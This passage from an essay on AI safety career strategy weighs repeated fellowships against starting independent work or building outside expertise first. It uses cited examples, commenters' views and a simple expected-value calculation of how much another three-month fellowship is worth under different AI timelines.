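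Another suggestion is to offer prizes for answering set research questions, so that people could prove themselves without a mentor. But someone has to set the questions and judge the answers, and one MATS mentor expected to get more research done by spending that time mentoring fellows. Prizes also pay only after the work is finished, so they do little for someone who needs to pay rent in the meantime.

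Research managers may be a better option. They help researchers plan their work and stay on track, and Zurek notes that they needn't be great researchers themselves. Hiring them costs money, but it could free senior researchers to give advice that only they can give.

### Fellowships as a way to get references

Defenders of fellowships can reasonably reply that the programs do more than add to the queue. Employers want to have worked with a candidate, or to hear from someone they trust who has, and a fellowship gives them that chance. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. A second fellowship is also easier to justify for this reason, since someone whose first mentor was unknown to employers may gain more from a trusted reference than from further training.

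The numbers are small, though. One round of Anthropic's fellowship took 32 people from more than 2,000 applicants, according to one of the fellows. At 35%, about 11 of them would get jobs. A reference creates a job only if it persuades an employer to fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. In other cases it only changes which applicant gets hired.

Three months is also a short time to judge a researcher. Employers told MATS that projects of this length often didn't show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

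Employers also asked for each fellow's mentor to write a standard evaluation of the fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Writing one would take a mentor far less time than supervising another fellowship, and the fellow could show it to several employers.

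## Committing early or building deep expertise instead

One suggestion for newcomers who accept these criticisms is to start useful work immediately, without a job or fellowship, instead of joining another programme. Another is to spend years learning a skill the field lacks, often in a job unrelated to AI safety, and to enter the field once employers need that skill.

### Starting work without a job

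A recent graduate called Pauliina made the case for starting immediately in *Stop Applying And Get To Work* in November 2025. The advice is for people who have short timelines, have struggled to get a position, can motivate themselves and have enough money to fall back on. Pauliina suggests that they:

1. Choose the risk they most want to reduce, and the one to three interventions that might reduce it most.
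2. Find out who is already working on those interventions.
3. Contact those people with specific offers of help.

If nobody is working on the problem, they can start a project themselves.

Pauliina mainly argues that repeated applications train people in "signaling competence rather than actually being competent". A finished project is also a signal, since it impresses employers, but someone may use it even if nobody hires the person who made it. Applying can also build skills. One commenter became a better writer through work tests, although only applicants who pass the first round take them.

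The plan depends on good volunteers being more likely to get hired or funded, which Pauliina assumes without giving figures. A forum user called plex, who helped edit the post, once gave a volunteer who had been doing good work control of the organisation behind AISafety.com, a site of resources for newcomers. Emily Marais, the web designer who wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, also volunteered for the site. Marais ran its user research, led the redesign of its events page and rebuilt another organisation's website, but after six months had only promising leads. Pauliina thinks people are unlikely to refuse free help from someone reliable, but one of the 18 experienced professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) offered to volunteer and still met high barriers.

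Unpaid work also requires savings. Pauliina had support from the EA Hotel, which provides free or cheap food and lodging to people working to improve the world. One commenter recommended having at least six months' more savings than a person plans to use. Another had seen people feel pressure to leave jobs or degrees even though leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. Several commenters preferred a part-time version, four to eight hours a week alongside a job. Over six months that adds up to 100 to 210 hours, roughly the length of a bootcamp, and the person keeps their salary.

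Another objection is that some work is hard to start alone. One commenter pointed out that lobbying takes a network, skills and credentials, and that people who don't know what they are doing can cause harm. *Your goal isn't really to get a job* describes policy work in Washington as dependent on personal trust, and advises newcomers to do their assigned work well before pushing their own topics. But according to *Policy career planning*, some policy questions are so new that a focused person can read nearly everything about them in a few months.

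Pauliina replied that the work can be as safe as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website, and that people should look for quick feedback and listen to it. This answers the objection for small tasks, but it is less convincing for the intervention Pauliina favours, an international treaty on red lines for AI, where the people best able to spot a mistake are senior and short of time.

Choosing an intervention also takes time. One commenter had spent so long on it that they now suggest listing five options and rolling dice. Even Pauliina's early commitment followed some exploration. Pauliina spent about two months mainly reading, and at some point tried a technical topic for another two before dropping it because feedback came too slowly.

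### Entering later with scarce skills

Richard Ngo gave nearly the opposite advice in *The career and the community* (2019). Ngo wanted most people in effective altruism to spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, and to do so more often outside the movement's own organisations. New graduates take up a supervisor's time, and Ngo guessed that they need six months to two years in a first job before their contribution outweighs it. Skills such as leading a team transfer well, so people can learn them elsewhere and come back able to work without supervision. Ngo thought they might then be more than ten times as valuable as they would have been straight after university.

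Ngo had no data for this and described several of the assumptions as unsubstantiated. The argument is more persuasive now than in 2019 because supervisors are scarce, and someone who arrives fully trained doesn't add to the shortage. But Ngo conceded that many people "fall into the trap of continually creating career capital" and never use it. This version of the loop can last much longer than a series of fellowships. A specialist also has to guess which skills will still be scarce when they finish, which is hard while AI is taking over more technical work.

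A PhD, the clearest example of the delay, takes three to seven years depending on the country, and *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* adds that students may wait months or years to learn whether a project worked. Alex Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, was less worried about the delay. In one of Lawsen's examples, starting six years later leaves a career with 45% of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective. Even so, Lawsen thought it looked like a mistake to do a PhD before checking whether one could enter the field directly, which is itself a cheap test.

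People in mid-career have already spent years building expertise. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) estimates that they could learn enough about AI safety from a week's reading and a weekend workshop. It argues that fellowships suit them poorly because few would give up a job for three months with no guarantee of another. Instead, organisers would invite people with strong track records to a workshop and direct those who want to switch careers towards grants. An event called Praxis has tried the invitation and workshop with champion debaters, but the proposal doesn't report how many changed careers. One commenter thought that some difficulty was useful because it selects for commitment, but accepted that family obligations can stop committed people too.

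80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* gives three encouraging examples. Renn, who had worked in communications for the UN and the Red Cross, found a communications job in five to six months. Nathan, a portfolio manager, became head of finance at an AI safety start-up after filling in a general application form. Cameron, a product manager in finance, took about 17 months and 20 applications to become a research manager at MATS, partly because they wanted a permanent job in London. Cameron and Nathan both wished they had moved sooner.

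80,000 Hours chose these three because they had succeeded. Seven of the 18 professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had reached a point where carrying on felt unsustainable. One had about 15 years' experience in digital products, but organisations couldn't work out how to use it. Another, who had spent most of their career in public health, repeatedly heard that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The three successful entrants all got jobs close to their previous work, so expertise may help most when an employer already has a post that matches it.

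Building skills in AI itself can mean doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch warned against telling people who care about safety to do this. Critch worried less about them speeding up AI than about them feeling pressure to pretend their work was relevant to safety. Companies would then have many employees who seemed to care about the risks, and everyone would feel safer than they should.

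Critch made an exception for very junior researchers who use general AI research to learn, and advised them to focus on learning before trying to contribute. A reader objected that people who mostly absorb knowledge don't find out whether they can produce research. The reader had seen excellent students get completely lost when they had to find a new problem. A specialist can reduce both risks by openly treating the job as training and trying some safety research early.

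### Stopping rules

People who recommend testing fit can reply that those who test endlessly aren't following their advice. *Always think never apply*, a satirical forum post, tells readers to protect their self-image by spending years on reading, independent projects and "little courses" without ever applying for anything.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration*, trying a path teaches people most when the path might be much better than their current best guess, they are very unsure about it, and they can learn about it fairly quickly. A third fellowship in the same kind of research will rarely meet all these conditions, because people should have learned most of what a fellowship can teach them about that path from the first two.

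80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* usually recommends starting with a strategy that is close to committing early. People rank their options by how much good each would do if it went unusually well, try one of the best, and stay if it goes well. If they aren't on track for that unusually good outcome, they move to the next option. The second strategy is to plan on trying several paths before choosing, which 80,000 Hours warns can delay commitment for years.

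A test also needs a result that would count as failure. Lawsen, who managed 80,000 Hours' career advisers, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people should be able to say what would convince them that the option isn't working. Someone who reads for two hours a week can be in the same position six months later. Lawsen would rather they spent ten hours over a weekend writing a report and sent it to people who could judge it. Cameron, for example, learned from a project after a BlueDot course that their technical skills were rusty, and they stopped aiming for research and looked at other roles.

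Lawsen and the podcast's host agreed that someone who has no success with 20 applications they had a decent chance with could reasonably stop trying to enter that field for now, though Lawsen said the right number might be much higher or lower. In the earlier example, three independent rejections lowered the chance that an applicant would make a good researcher from 20% to 15%. Twenty would lower it to about 3%. Real rejections are weaker evidence because programmes use similar filters.

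In *How much career exploration is enough?*, the productivity coach Lynette Bye suggests recording each week how likely one is to choose each option, as percentages totalling 100. Someone might start at 40% for research, 35% for policy and 25% for their old job, then move to 65%, 20% and 15% after a project. If the numbers barely change for several weeks and no important news is due, it is probably time to commit, even if no option is close to 100%. She recommends reviewing the choice about once a year.

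Bye's method works for people who can't decide. It is less useful to someone who settled on research a year ago and can't get hired, because their numbers will already have stopped changing. They need to know whether another programme would improve their chances of getting a job, which is a question about career capital.

### Research on exploring before settling

Some of the support for exploring comes from the secretary problem, a mathematical puzzle in which an employer sees candidates one at a time and can't go back to anyone they have rejected. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by rejecting the first 37% and then taking the first person who beats everyone so far. The puzzle has no penalty for time spent exploring, so 80,000 Hours suggests a lower share for careers, 5–20%, or two to eight years. For a ten-year career, that share is 6 to 24 months. If only three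 years count, it is about two to seven months, and two fellowships would use up most of that.

80,000 Hours also cites a study by the economist Steven Levitt, in which 22,500 people who were torn over a big life change tossed a coin to decide. Levitt followed up after two and six months, and people who had made an important change were 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. 80,000 Hours wouldn't be surprised if a repeat found a smaller effect. The study measured happiness, and a change that makes people happier may not make their work more useful. The result also supports leaving a loop of exploration and upskilling as much as it supports leaving a job, since both are changes.

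Creative workers and scientists have tended to have their "hot streaks" after exploring several areas, and David Epstein argues in *Range* that athletes who try several sports before choosing one tend to be more successful. Neither finding transfers easily to fellowships, because scientists can publish while they explore and young athletes have years to try different sports. Someone with short timelines may have neither advantage.

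### What another three months is worth

A simple calculation shows why sensible people disagree about a further test. Suppose the test takes c months out of the T months that a person has left to do useful work. There is a chance p that it leads them to a better option, which raises their output by a proportion g. During the test they produce a share w of their normal output. The test pays if:

p × g × (T − c) > c × (1 − w)

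The left side is the expected gain over the remaining months, and the right side is the work lost during the test, both measured in months of normal output. The table uses invented numbers for a three-month fellowship with a 25% chance of leading to an option 20% better.

| Months left | Share of normal output during the fellowship | Expected gain | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 5.85 | 3 | Yes |
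| 36 | 0 | 1.65 | 3 | No |
| 36 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.5 | Yes |

If the fellow produces nothing useful during the fellowship, it is worthwhile only for someone with more than 63 months left. If they produce half their normal output, 33 months is enough. People with different timelines can therefore agree about a fellowship where fellows do useful research but disagree about a course that only teaches.

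How much someone gives up to test their fit also depends on what they would otherwise do. Someone whose alternative is three more months of applications may lose nothing by doing even a modest fellowship project, while a professional who leaves a useful job gives up much more. *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* suggests a lower-commitment approach for technology workers who are already looking for jobs. They can add a few AI safety applications to their normal search and go further only if they get interviews or other signs of fit.

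Each further test is less worthwhile because it is less likely to change the person's mind. If a second fellowship has only a 10% chance of doing so and produces nothing useful, it is worthwhile only for someone with more than 153 months (nearly 13 years) left. However, this calculation leaves out career capital, such as a trusted reference.

Long training is more sensitive to timelines. If someone has ten years left when they start, and spends two of them building skills with no useful output, they must become 1.25 times as productive to break even. If they have only three years left, they must become three times as productive. Ngo's guess of a tenfold gain would justify the delay in both cases, but a 50% gain would justify it only with ten years left.

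Most people don't know how long they have. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. A new graduate and a senior official, for example, have very different influence today. The calculation above depends on the average number of months left. For someone who thinks 36 and 120 months are equally likely, that average is 78, so the first fellowship would be worth doing even if it produced nothing useful.

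That average counts a month of work ten years from now the same as a month now. A commenter on Lawsen's post about PhDs argued that early work is worth more because the field is still small, and that doing a year of field-building one year earlier makes it 10–20% more valuable. With ten years left, the first fellowship is still worth doing if the figure is 10% (it gains 3.7 months and loses 3.0), but not if it is 20% (it gains 2.6 and loses 2.9). Lawsen replied that later work has advantages too, since people will know more about what advanced AI looks like, and experienced researchers may be more useful once there are more juniors to direct.
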